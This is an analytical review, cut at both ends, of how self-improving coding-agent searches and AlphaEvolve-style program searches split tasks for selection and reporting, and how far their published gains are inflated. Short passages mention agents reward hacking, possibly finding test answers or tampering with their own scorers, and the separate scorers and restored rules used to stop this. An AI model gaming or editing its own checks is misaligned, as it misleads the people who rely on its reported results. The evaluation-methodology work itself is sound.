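| | 50 selection tasks | All 225 tasks | Other 175 tasks (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 7 (14.0%) | 32 (14.2%) | 25 (14.3%) |
| Final agent | 19 (38.0%) | 69 (30.7%) | 50 (28.6%) |
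| Gain | 24.0 points | 16.4 points | 14.3 points |

On this estimate, the final agent's inflation is about 9 points and the overstatement is about 10. Around two fifths of the gain on the selection tasks did not carry over to the rest of the benchmark. The part that did is substantial. The final agent solved twice as many of the 175 tasks as the starting agent, and the difference of 25 tasks is too large to be due to chance.

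It is safe to assume that the benchmark has 225 tasks, because aider gives that size and 14.2% and 30.7% correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 225. The assumption about reruns is more doubtful. If the winner solved 19 of the 50 partly by luck, it probably solved fewer of them when Zhang and colleagues ran it again, which would mean it solved more of the 175. If it solved 16 of the 50 instead of 19, its score on the 175 would be 30.3% and the gain there would be 16 points.

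Nine of the 175 tasks belong to the 10-task first stage, which leaves 166 held-out tasks that had no role in the search. (The tenth first-stage task, a Python exercise about dominoes, appears in both of the paper's task lists.) The final agent had to solve at least five of the first 10 tasks to reach the second stage, so its score on the 166 is probably a little lower than 28.6%.

The main weakness of the estimate is the small number of selection tasks. Even if the final agent solved every task that the starting agent solved, the 10-point overstatement would have a standard error of more than 6 points. The true figure for searches like this one could be 4 points or 16. The estimate also doesn't justify cutting the SWE-bench gain by the same two fifths. That search tested its best versions on 200 tasks, which reduces the effect of luck, but the tasks came from only three projects, which increases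 the risk of overfitting to them.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times. The final scores averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on the 50 tasks would produce these figures. If those were the scores and the published run is one of the three, it was the lowest, so the team did not pick a lucky run to publish. But the repeats can't show whether the scores are too high, because they too use scores on the selection set. If every search inflates its winner's score by about 10 points, the three scores will agree closely and all be about 10 points too high.

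### Later searches on the same 60 tasks

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) appeared at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine and also edits its own code. It always builds on its best-scoring version, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an open-ended archive of parents. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) gives SICA's main result as a rise from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. A random subset should resemble the whole benchmark better than a subset drawn from three projects. But random sampling doesn't prevent selection leakage if the search also ranks its versions by their scores on that subset, as SICA appears to do.

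Two successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine reused its task lists. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that a version's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Their search picks parents by the combined success rate of a version and all its descendants. It also evaluates versions one task at a time, so that weak ones don't use up dozens of evaluations. Their main comparison used the 60 SWE-bench tasks from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first two stages. Those tasks supplied both the scores for selection and the published result, a rise from 40.0% to 56.7%.

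The search created about 55 versions with a budget of 800 evaluations, so the average version attempted only about 15 of the 60 tasks. Wang and colleagues ranked versions by a percentile of their estimated success rate instead of the raw score, to guard against versions that look good after a few lucky tasks. They reran the two older searches with the same newer base models. The final agents solved 34 of the 60 tasks for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA (which kept hitting errors partway through). With 60 tasks, the standard error of each score is about four tasks, so these results provide little evidence about which search is best.

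Wang and colleagues then ran a larger search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 evaluations. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Luck affects the score less with 500 tasks, and all 12 projects are represented. But the search used every task to select the winner, so no Verified task was left for a held-out score. Wang and colleagues concede that agents designed by people or by machines may overfit to the benchmark, and they tested transfer on other benchmarks.

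Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, change the diagnosis step. Their proposer can compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. The first comparison is partly a safeguard against fit: a fault that shows up in two tasks is less likely to be a peculiarity of one of them. They also state that agents had no access to private tests or test results during the search. But selection and reporting still share the same tasks. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, a gain of six tasks. (Liu and colleagues also used subsets of two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, but only for transfer tests.)

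On Polyglot, Liu and colleagues ran their search on the Darwin Gödel Machine's 10-task and 50-task lists combined. Because the dominoes exercise is repeated, this "60-task" set seems to contain 59 tasks, and the published percentages fit 59. The score on this set rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, or from 30 tasks to 55. The final agent scored 93.3% on all 225 tasks. Subtracting the selection set, as before, shows that it solved 155 of the other 166 tasks, or 93.4%. The final agent's score on the selection set therefore shows no inflation, although a score this close to 100% leaves little room for any.

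The gain is harder to judge. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues describe a rise from 50.8% to 93.3%, but the first figure is the starting agent's score on 59 tasks and the second is the final agent's score on all 225. The gain on the full benchmark is smaller than 42.5 points if the starting agent would score above 50.8% on the other 166 tasks, and larger if it would score below that. Running the starting agent on all 225 tasks would show the gain on the full benchmark.

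### A steering split and a reporting split

Darzi and colleagues divide the tasks in Polyglot and HumanEval+ (164 short Python problems) into three sets before the search begins. They use a "fit split" of 16 tasks to train a simple formula that predicts which proposed edits are worth trying. They then use a "steering split" of 64 Polyglot tasks or 48 HumanEval+ tasks to choose the parents, the archive and the version that the search returns. The published scores come only from the reporting set, which is the remaining 145 Polyglot tasks or 100 HumanEval+ tasks.

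| Search | Tasks that select | Tasks that report | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 60, then 200 for the best versions | The same 200 | 20.0% to 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 10, then 50 | All 225, including those 50 | 14.2% to 30.7% |
| SICA | Apparently the random Verified subset | Random Verified subset | 17% to 53% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, small run | 60 Verified tasks | The same 60 | 40.0% to 56.7% |
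| Huxley-Gödel Machine, large run | All 500 Verified tasks | The same 500 | 53.2% to 61.4% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 60 Verified tasks | The same 60 | 68.3% to 78.3% |
| Budget search with GPT-4o, Polyglot | 64 steering tasks | 145 other tasks | 22.0% to 28.4% |

The budget search gained between 4 and 8 points on the reporting tasks across two base models and two benchmarks, with each gain averaged over twelve runs. These gains are smaller than the others in the table, although the largest, 7.8 points, is close to the 8.2 points gained in the large Huxley-Gödel Machine run. The simple harness is probably a bigger reason for the smaller gains than the split. It is only a prompt and a short loop that writes a solution, tests it and retries once, so a search has less to improve than in a full coding agent.

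Darzi and colleagues also tried the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of picking parents, with the same harness and splits. This method gained 3.7 points on the Polyglot reporting tasks with GPT-4o and 6.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the budget search beat it by 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7. Twelve runs on 100 tasks were too few to tell which method was better, which is a reason for caution about the two-task leads Wang and colleagues found on 60 tasks.

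The fit split is a small example of selection on very few tasks. Before each search, Darzi and colleagues scored 96 edits four times each on its 16 tasks. With GPT-4o on Polyglot, the edit that scored highest on those tasks reached 24.2% on the reporting tasks, only 2.2 points above the starting agent. They don't publish steering-split scores for the versions the searches returned, so their results give a fair estimate of the gain but don't show how much the steering tasks would have overstated it.

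Each Polyglot search used 9,280 task evaluations. Scoring the starting and final agents on the 145 reporting tasks adds only 290, or about 3%.

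## Searches that set aside a test split, from ADAS to AIDE²

ADAS divided its benchmarks into validation and test questions in 2024, before the Darwin Gödel Machine, and several searches from 2026 divide theirs more carefully. But a test split protects the reported score only if nobody uses it to choose an agent, and the ADAS experiments partly break that rule.

### ADAS and its test scores

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write new agents as short Python programs that call GPT-3.5. Before each new design, ADAS gives GPT-4 the code of every earlier agent and its score on the validation questions. It provides no logs of failed questions, only error messages if the new agent's code crashes, so ADAS has almost no diagnostic set. It never gives GPT-4 the test questions or the scores on them.

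The team ran separate searches on five benchmarks. For ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles, they tried 25 designs, using 20 validation and 60 test questions. They ran each agent five times on every question to average out the randomness in GPT-3.5's answers. For DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (school maths in several languages) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), they used 128 validation and 800 test questions and ran each agent once. GPQA (graduate-level science) is smaller, so they used 32 validation and 166 test questions, again with five runs. They tried 30 designs on each of these last four benchmarks.

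In ADAS, validation scores influence what GPT-4 writes next, but every agent stays in the archive, whatever its score. The main selection therefore happens after the search, when the researchers choose which agent to present.

On ARC, ADAS used the test set to select agents. It scored every discovered agent on the 60 test questions to plot the progress of the search, then tried the three with the highest test accuracy with other base models. The agent it presents as the best on ARC also has the highest test accuracy, 13.7%. By the definition used here, those 60 questions are both a selection set and a reporting set.

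It is less clear how Hu and colleagues chose the agents for their main results on the other four benchmarks. Neither the paper nor the README published with the code gives a rule, and the paper's pseudocode returns the whole archive. The paper lists three "top agents" from the MGSM search in descending order of test accuracy, and the main result of 53.4% comes from the first. This is consistent with choosing by test score, but an agent chosen by validation score could also have the highest test score of the three.

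Suppose that they did pick the highest test score every time. The best-of-$K$ calculation, with standard errors taken from the published confidence intervals, shows how much luck this could add:

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | ADAS agent | Gain | Possible luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 8.0 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| DROP | 65.8 | 79.4 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 53.4 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
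| MMLU | 65.9 | 69.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are much too large for this kind of luck to explain. Luck alone could produce gains about as large as those on MMLU and GPQA, and it could account for more than half of the ARC gain. These figures probably overstate the role of luck in ADAS's results, because the agents all answered the same questions, which makes their errors less independent, and because the best of several hand-designed agents also benefits from some luck. The three ARC agents also beat every hand-designed agent when they ran with GPT-4, which lucky runs with GPT-3.5 wouldn't explain.

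A test split also can't show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the search. When Hu and colleagues started a search on MGSM with an empty archive, the resulting agent scored 67.5% on the test set, 14 points higher than the agent from the main search. They suggest that the empty archive encouraged GPT-4 to explore more widely, but the difference could also be ordinary variation between searches.

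### Choosing by training score

A later experiment makes clear which questions were used to select the agent. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran ADAS-style searches on four of the same benchmarks. They selected the agent with the best score on the training questions, then scored it on separate test questions. Their "training" questions serve the same purpose as ADAS's validation questions. For comparison, they selected the best of the seven agents in the initial archive in the same way.

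These are their results for the version of the search that copies ADAS, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Selection score | Test score | Inflation | Best initial agent, test | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 71.4 | 71.9 | −0.5 | 64.8 | 7.1 |
| MGSM | 41.4 | 41.2 | 0.2 | 38.4 | 2.8 |
| MMLU | 74.7 | 66.2 | 8.5 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| GPQA | 32.3 | 29.7 | 2.6 | 30.0 | −0.3 |

The inflation averages just under 3 points, and most of it comes from MMLU, whose training questions may have been easier than its test questions. Checking this would require the initial agents' scores on the training questions, which the team's results table omits. Without those scores, the inflation doesn't show how much, if at all, the gain was overstated.

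El and colleagues also tried two other ways of using the archive. In one, the proposer sees only the seven initial agents, so it can't learn from the search. In the other, it sees the seven agents with the best training scores so far. The second method averaged slightly higher on the training questions (60.3 against 60.0) but slightly lower on the test questions (55.2 against 55.9). Differences of less than a point mean little with three runs, but the ranking of the two methods would have been reversed if only selection scores had been published.

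Both methods also gained much more on MGSM than the copy of ADAS did. Their test scores were 13 and 15 points above the best initial agent's, close to the 14.4-point gain that Hu and colleagues reported. So a search can produce a gain of that size on MGSM even when the test questions are not used to choose the agent. This makes the original result more believable, whatever rule Hu and colleagues used to choose theirs.

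### Public and private scores in AIDE²

AIDE² is a search from the company Weco AI that improves an AI research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent starts each task with some existing code and a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. It writes and runs new versions of the code until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, then submits one version. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent.

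Each task has two scores. The inner agent sees the public score as it works and uses it to decide which version of the code to develop next. After the agent submits its solution, the researchers score it on private data that the agent never saw. An agent's grade is its private score averaged over several runs of every task in the selection benchmark. The outer loop keeps a rewritten agent only if its grade is higher than the best so far.

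The private score guards against overfitting to the public score. If an agent trains 50 classifiers on one task and submits the one with the best public score, that score probably overstates the classifier's performance, for the same reason that a selection score overstates an agent's. An outer loop that used public scores would favour agents that are good at exploiting this, so the loop uses private scores, which favour agents whose solutions work on new data from the same task.

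The private data are hidden from the inner agent, but the search uses them to select agents, so they aren't held out in the sense used here. The outer agent can also inspect the files that each evaluation leaves behind, so diagnosis and selection draw on the same tasks. Srikanth and colleagues write that private grades "cannot by themselves establish generalization beyond candidate selection", and they use four other benchmarks to test that generalization.

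### Seven accepted rewrites

The main run took eight days and produced 99 proposed rewrites, making 100 versions with the starting agent. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rewrites, and Gemini 3 Flash was the base model for the agents under test. The outer loop accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

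A search that keeps the highest grade will record repeated improvements even if nothing improves. If all 100 versions were equally good and their grades differed only by luck, version number $n$ would have a $1/n$ chance of setting a new record, which adds up to about four accepted rewrites on average. Srikanth and colleagues treat repeated improvements as evidence of a sustained trend, since a single good rewrite could be a fluke. But the seven rewrites accepted in one run are not enough to rule out luck, and the other two runs accepted four or fewer.

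The timing of the accepted rewrites is somewhat better evidence against luck. If only luck were involved, most of them would come early, when there are few grades to beat. There would be about 2.3 on average from step 10 onwards, and the main run had five. The expected number would be even lower if most rewrites made the agent worse, which is plausible.

The rise is hard to judge without knowing how noisy the grades are. With a standard error of 0.03 per grade, the best of 100 equally good versions would be expected to beat the average by 0.075, which is the entire rise. With a standard error of 0.01, luck would explain only a third of it. The comparison to AIDE-human, a research agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years, has a similar problem. AIDE-human scored 0.749 on the selection benchmark, 0.029 below the final agent, but only the final agent had been picked from 100 versions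 for its grade on those tasks.

### Four external benchmarks

The external benchmarks have none of these problems because they did not influence the search. Srikanth and colleagues used them to test the starting agent, the version accepted at step 47, the final version from step 85, and AIDE-human.

| Benchmark | What the agent works on | Tasks | Runs per task | Better of the two evolved versions |
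|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimisation problems from programming contests | 10 | 10 | Step 85 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 22 | 3 | Step 47 |
| FML-Bench | Research codebases in machine learning | 18 | 3 | Step 85 |
| WeatherBench 2 | A physics-based weather model | 1 | 3 | Step 47 |

Both evolved versions beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and the final version matched or beat AIDE-human on all four. Because the comparison with AIDE-human holds for the final version alone, it doesn't depend on picking whichever version did better on each benchmark. This is good evidence that the search found something useful beyond the tasks used for selection.

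The external results are weaker evidence that the agent kept improving until the end. The search accepted two more rewrites after step 47, and both raised the grade, but the step-47 version is still better on two of the four benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues say some of this is to be expected because the grade averages over very different kinds of task. That would explain the mixed results, but so would the two late rewrites having been accepted mostly by luck. The external results don't favour either explanation.

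Three of the benchmarks resemble the selection benchmark but share no tasks with it. WeatherBench 2 is the exception, since the selection benchmark contained no weather forecasting or physics. Both evolved versions found nearly the same improvement to the weather model in all three runs, while the starting agent and AIDE-human each found a comparable one in at most one run. Because this result comes from a single task, it shows that the evolved versions can repeat this success but not how often they would succeed on other scientific code.

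The team also measured reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing what the task intended, on another family of tasks outside the selection benchmark. The rate fell from 55% to 32% during the search, compared with 39% for AIDE-human. Selecting agents by score could easily have raised the rate instead.

### VERSE and its three sets of tasks

AIDE² uses the same tasks for diagnosis and selection. VERSE, a search for better coding-agent harnesses, separates all three uses. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, note that many searches of this sort report results on the benchmark they searched on, and they set out to avoid it. Their tasks come from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub issues in the same format as SWE-bench that gains new issues every month:

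- 110 training tasks, whose logs the proposer reads
- 50 validation tasks, which choose the harness to report
- 108 test tasks from the March 2026 release
- 107 newer test tasks from the July 2026 release

The training and validation tasks date from February 2026 or earlier. Like the March test tasks, they are all in Python. Only 20 of the July tasks are in Python, and the rest are in Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript. The newer issues also reduce the risk of contamination.

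After each round, the proposer receives its validation accuracy, the identifiers of the validation tasks that its latest edit fixed or broke, and whether those changes held up on a rerun. It never receives the content of the tasks or the agent's logs on them. If the identifiers follow the usual SWE-bench pattern, they name the project, so they could show the proposer that its edit had helped with one project and hurt another. Wang, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy because of this feedback, and derive a bound on the gap that depends on how much the feedback reveals. The search receives no feedback from the two test sets.

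VERSE's own idea is that the proposer should be able to try out a draft edit on a few training tasks before submitting it, and should also rewrite its own tools and instructions between rounds. An early experiment tested these two ingredients separately, starting from an existing search called Meta-Harness. Each search ran for six rounds. The table gives accuracy on the March test tasks, averaged over three runs, for the harness with the best validation accuracy and for the harness from the last round:

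| Search | Round that validation chose | Chosen harness | Last harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, no search | – | 33.95% | 33.95% |
| Meta-Harness | 4 | 39.20% | 35.80% |
| With self-rewriting only | 0 | 31.79% | 31.79% |
| With trial runs only | 5 | 39.81% | 37.65% |
| With both | 6 | 41.05% | 41.05% |

Using the validation set, the researchers picked the harness from round 4, Meta-Harness's best round. Reporting the last harness instead would have lowered the score by 3.4 points. They could also have found round 4 by scoring every round on the test set, as in the ADAS experiment on ARC, but then the same data would have both selected the harness and produced its reported score.

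Over 18 runs, including later experiments, the harness chosen by validation matched or beat the one from the last round 15 times. It scored up to 6.8 points higher and never more than 1.6 points lower. The count of 15 slightly overstates the benefit of choosing by validation, because it includes any runs where validation chose the last round and the two harnesses were therefore the same.

The third row of the table happens to show how noisy the test scores are. In that search, no round beat the starting harness on validation, so the search selected the starting harness, and the team tested it again. It scored 31.79%, compared with 33.95% in the first row. The same harness's scores therefore differed by more than 2 points between two tests of three runs each. The search with both ingredients beat the one with trial runs only by 1.2 points, which is less than that difference, and each row comes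 from a single search.

In the main experiments, the team added VERSE to four published searches, and it improved all four on both test sets. The best harness from VERSE scored 42.3% on the March tasks and 37.7% on the July tasks, while the strongest searches without it scored 39.2% and 29.3%. The March lead of 3.1 points is only about three tasks, which would not be convincing without the consistent improvement across all four searches. The July lead is nine tasks. This larger lead is a little surprising because the July tasks are less like the training tasks, and fit to the training tasks should produce the opposite pattern.

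### Selection without task scores

A search can also prevent selection leakage by selecting agents without using task scores. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built a search called ELITE that never runs its new agents on benchmark tasks. In each round, a language model reads the current agent's code, lists several weaknesses, and writes a separate fix for each. The model then compares the fixes and combines those it judges to work well together into one new agent.

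Scripts still confirm that each version compiles, loads its modules and has the parts an agent needs. The combined agent must also pass short tests of its main loop and tool calls. If it fails, the search keeps the previous agent. These checks can reject broken agents but can't rank working ones. Performance collapsed when the team removed them.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE's starting agent scored 60.0% and its final agent 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took roughly nine times as long as ELITE. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% and took roughly three times as long.

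Since the search used no task scores, its gain of almost 26 points can't come from luck in selecting versions or from fit to those 60 tasks during the search. The gain shows that a coding agent can improve this much without selection leakage, which makes the large gains of the score-based searches easier to believe. It also raises doubts about how much the scores contribute, because the two score-based searches finished less than 3 points ahead, or fewer than two tasks out of 60. If they used the same tasks for selection and reporting, as they did in their original papers, selection could account for the whole lead.

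Leakage could still have come from the choices that Ren, Rong and colleagues had to make about the prompts, the number of fixes per round and the number of rounds. If they made those choices after looking at scores on the 60 tasks, they used the tasks for selection even though the search itself did not. Every method discussed in this section has this weakness, but it is the only obvious one left in this experiment.

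### A separate scorer

An agent that can run code might find the test answers. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes an experiment designed to make this difficult. The agent improves a program that solves a task, such as playing the game 2048, and leaves its own harness unchanged. The experiment tests whether the agent builds something different when its instructions include short statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes over safe ones.

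The agent works in a folder that contains a development split and a scorer for it. The held-out split is stored outside the folder. After the run ends, a separate scorer uses the held-out split to score the program that the agent saved after each of the 15 iterations. The team also runs scripts that check the task files for leaked answers and confirm that the scoring is intact. The instructions forbid the agent to change the benchmark or the scorer, and the system restores these rules at the start of each iteration in case the agent has edited them.

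The splits depend on the structure of each task. In one task, the agent develops a program to pack circles into a square, using odd numbers of circles from 27 to 99. The held-out split consists of 38 even numbers. It would detect a program that had stored good packings for particular numbers, but not one that works only for this range of sizes, because every even number has an odd neighbour in the development split. In another task, the agent has to recognise when two product listings describe the same item, and none of the held-out products appear in the development split.

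Like Hu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues score every version on the held-out data. The difference is in what they do with the scores. Their main result is the score of the program from the last iteration, averaged over ten runs, so a lucky score in an earlier iteration can't affect which program they report. (They also report an average over all iterations, which doesn't involve choosing one either.)

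The separate scorer protects the results from an agent that tampers with its own tests, but it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. Liang and colleagues compare four value statements and a meaningless placebo text with a control on six tasks, which gives 30 comparisons of final scores. A few of these would probably look significant by chance, and one of the six placebo comparisons does ($p = 0.037$). Their strongest finding, that the statement encouraging openness to change beats the control, is safer because it pools all six tasks ($p < 0.001$).

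### What the splits separate and what they cost

| Search | Diagnosis | Selection | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS on ARC | Crash messages only | 60 test questions, after 20 validation questions guided the search | The same 60 test questions |
| ADAS-style search by El and colleagues | Crash messages only | Training questions | Separate test questions |
| AIDE² | Selection benchmark | Private scores on the same tasks | 51 tasks from four other benchmarks |
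| VERSE | 110 training tasks | 50 validation tasks | 108 test tasks and 107 newer ones |
| ELITE | No tasks | No tasks | 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks |
| Liang and colleagues | Development split | Development split | Held-out split |

VERSE is the only one of these searches that uses three separate sets of tasks. Its total of 375 tasks is more than many benchmarks can supply, but SWE-rebench has enough because it keeps adding new issues. A clean test adds proportionally more runs when the search is short. If each round runs every training and validation task once, a six-round search takes around 1,000 runs, and testing a single harness three times on both test sets adds 645. The final test added only 3% to the much longer budget search on Polyglot.

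For AIDE², one pass through the four external benchmarks takes 223 runs per agent, or 892 for the four agents the team compared. Each run is a complete attempt at a research problem, so testing all 100 versions this way would have been impractical. Liang and colleagues could score every version because their scorer only has to run a finished program, which for their programming-contest task takes at most two seconds on each of 150 test cases.

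In ADAS, Hu and colleagues could have chosen one agent by its validation score and tested only that agent. Its test score would have been unbiased, although with only 20 validation questions they might have chosen a worse agent. This design would also have required fewer answers. Scoring 25 agents five times each on the 20 ARC validation questions takes 2,500 answers, and scoring them all five times on the 60 test questions takes another 7,500. Testing only the chosen agent would have reduced those 7,500 test answers to 300.

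## AlphaEvolve-style program searches: when a separate reporting set is needed

The searches described so far improve an agent that will later face new tasks. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, usually improves a program for one problem its user specifies in advance. Sometimes solving that problem is the whole goal. For example, if the search finds a better way to fit 26 circles into a square than any known before, the result doesn't have to work on any other cases. In other applications, the user scores the program on some examples and hopes it will do as well on the rest. The published score can then overstate the gain in the same ways that a coding agent's score can.

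### How a program search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search that starts from two things the user provides. One is a complete but possibly crude program, with markers around the parts that the search may change. The other is an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. Each step of the search then goes as follows:

1. The system draws a parent program from a database, plus a few other programs as inspiration.
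2. It puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores and the results of running them.
3. A language model writes an edit to the parent.
4. The system applies the edit, and the evaluator scores the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, where later steps can draw on it.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also preserves some variety, much like the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the same system, compares the process to natural selection.

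The evaluator's test cases serve as both the diagnostic set and the selection set, because the evaluator's output goes into the prompts and its scores influence which programs the search extends. The loop does not require a reporting set. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the documentation for the commercial version, users choose the metrics. They must also decide whether to keep any cases out of the search.

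In *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer*, Imbue, a company that makes tools for checking the work of coding agents, describes its own AlphaEvolve-style search, which partly separates its data. The model that writes the edits receives failures from a training set, and a different scoring set determines each program's fitness. Imbue separated the two sets to discourage edits that help only with the failures the model has just received. The article describes no third set for reporting.

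### The evaluation cascade

Scoring a single program in AlphaEvolve can take around 100 hours of computing time, so running every program on every test case is wasteful. Novikov and colleagues therefore offer an optional evaluation cascade. A new program first runs at a small scale, which catches faulty code. If it passes, it runs on the first group of test cases, and it moves on to a harder group only if its results on all the earlier groups were promising enough.

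Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs, and the cascade has three stages that take 1, 10 and 100 minutes per program. If a fifth of the programs pass each of the first two stages, 200 reach the second and 40 reach the third. The cascade takes 7,000 minutes in total, compared with 111,000 for running every program through every stage.

But the scores of those 40 programs on the final group still influence which one the user keeps, so the cascade doesn't separate selection from reporting. Staged evaluation of coding agents doesn't separate them either.

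With the cascade, fewer programs can get a lucky score at the final stage. If all the programs were equally good, the best of 40 would exceed its true score there by 2.2 standard errors on average, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000. That reduction of about a third is useful, but removing the rest of the excess would take a separate reporting set.

### When the score is the result

Whether the user needs a separate reporting set depends on what the evaluator measures. A goal-checking evaluator tests directly for what the user wants, such as a valid geometric construction. A sampling evaluator tests a program on some of the cases it will have to handle, such as last month's workloads or one year's exam questions.

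AlphaEvolve's best-known result came from a goal-checking evaluator. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications with the textbook method and 49 with Strassen's 1969 method applied recursively. AlphaEvolve found a method for matrices of complex numbers that takes 48. Each such method corresponds to a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple terms, one for each multiplication. For 4×4 matrices, the table has 4,096 entries. If the 48 terms add up to the right value in every entry, the method is correct for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

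The search improved a program that looks for these terms by numerical optimisation. The evaluator ran each program from several random starting points on a chosen set of matrix sizes. For each size, it recorded the smallest number of terms the program reached and how often it reached that number. It rounded every number in a solution to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that an approximate solution couldn't pass as an exact one.

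Selection can't inflate this result. A search might try thousands of programs and find the 48-term solution by luck, but the solution would still multiply every pair of matrices correctly. The best-of-$K$ calculation applies to scores that vary around a true value, but here the evaluator determines the true value exactly. The same is true of the system's arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Anyone can check it by calculating the distances between the spheres. Novikov and colleagues tried more than 50 mathematical problems, matching the best known construction on about 75% of them and beating it on about 20%.

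This holds only for claims about the constructions. A claim that the improved optimisation program was good at finding fast multiplication methods in general would need a test on other matrix sizes, because the sizes used in the search would be only a sample.

An evaluator that checks the goal directly can also contain mistakes. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source search from Sakana AI in the style of AlphaEvolve. The search placed 26 circles in a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Its checker tolerated errors of up to one millionth, and the winning arrangement broke the exact rules very slightly. Shrinking every radius by a hundred-millionth made the arrangement valid and lowered the sum from 2.63598310 to 2.63598284. That loss is hundreds of times smaller than the lead over AlphaEvolve's 2.6358, so the corrected result is still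 a record.

Other mistakes are harder to find. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. They needed a better statement of the goal, which a separate reporting set wouldn't have given them, because an evaluator that omits a constraint omits it on every case.

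### Kernel shapes and data-centre workloads

Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that multiplies matrices on its AI chips during the training of its Gemini models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve tried to improve the heuristic that chooses a tile size for each shape. The evaluator measured the kernel's running time on the chips.

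The evaluator tests each kernel heuristic on only a sample of input shapes, so a heuristic that is fast on those shapes may be slow on others. Novikov and colleagues collected realistic shapes from people who use the kernel and divided them in half. The search minimised running time on one half, the training set, and they used the other half to test whether the heuristic worked more generally. They report that the heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one Google's experts had designed, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

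The white paper gives the 23% as an average "across all kernels" and doesn't report the two halves separately. If the figure comes from the evaluation half alone, it is a fair estimate for similar shapes. If it pools the halves, the gain could be 28% on the training shapes and 18% on the held-out ones, or 23% on both. The team had already done the difficult part, which was keeping half of the shapes out of the search. Reporting a separate figure for each half would have shown readers any overstatement.

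For a second problem, assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, the team tested on later data. A poor assignment can fill a machine's memory while leaving its processors idle. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for ranking the machines that could take a job, and a simulator scored each rule on historical snapshots of workloads and machine capacity. The team then tested the chosen rule on an unseen set of recent workloads, where it beat the existing rule. They deployed it across all of Google's data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of total computing resources on average.

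Novikov and colleagues publish no scores from the simulator or the test set, so the inflation is unknown here too. It matters less because the 0.7% comes from measurements after deployment, and the aim was to save resources in the real data centres. The rule's simple form also limits how closely it could fit the historical data. It adds four terms, all calculated from the shares of a machine's free processor and memory capacity that the job would use, and has no finely tuned constants.

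An evaluator can measure one goal directly but test another on only a sample of inputs. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve sped up the attention calculation, a core part of modern language models, by 32% for one configuration that Google runs at scale. Google wanted that configuration to be faster, so the speed measurement tested the goal directly. But the evaluator tested each edited version's correctness only on random inputs, so an edit could pass and still fail on another input. Human experts therefore confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

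### Three years of exam questions

ShinkaEvolve's experiment with exam questions is closer to the coding-agent searches because it improves the harness around a frozen base model. The questions come from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Lange and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as the base model and allowed each agent at most ten calls to it per question. The search ran for 75 generations and scored every candidate three times on all 30 questions from 2024.

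The team then tested the search's discoveries on questions from 2023 and 2025, which played no part in the search.

| AIME year | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Selection, 30 questions, three runs each | Clear gain over hand-designed agents |
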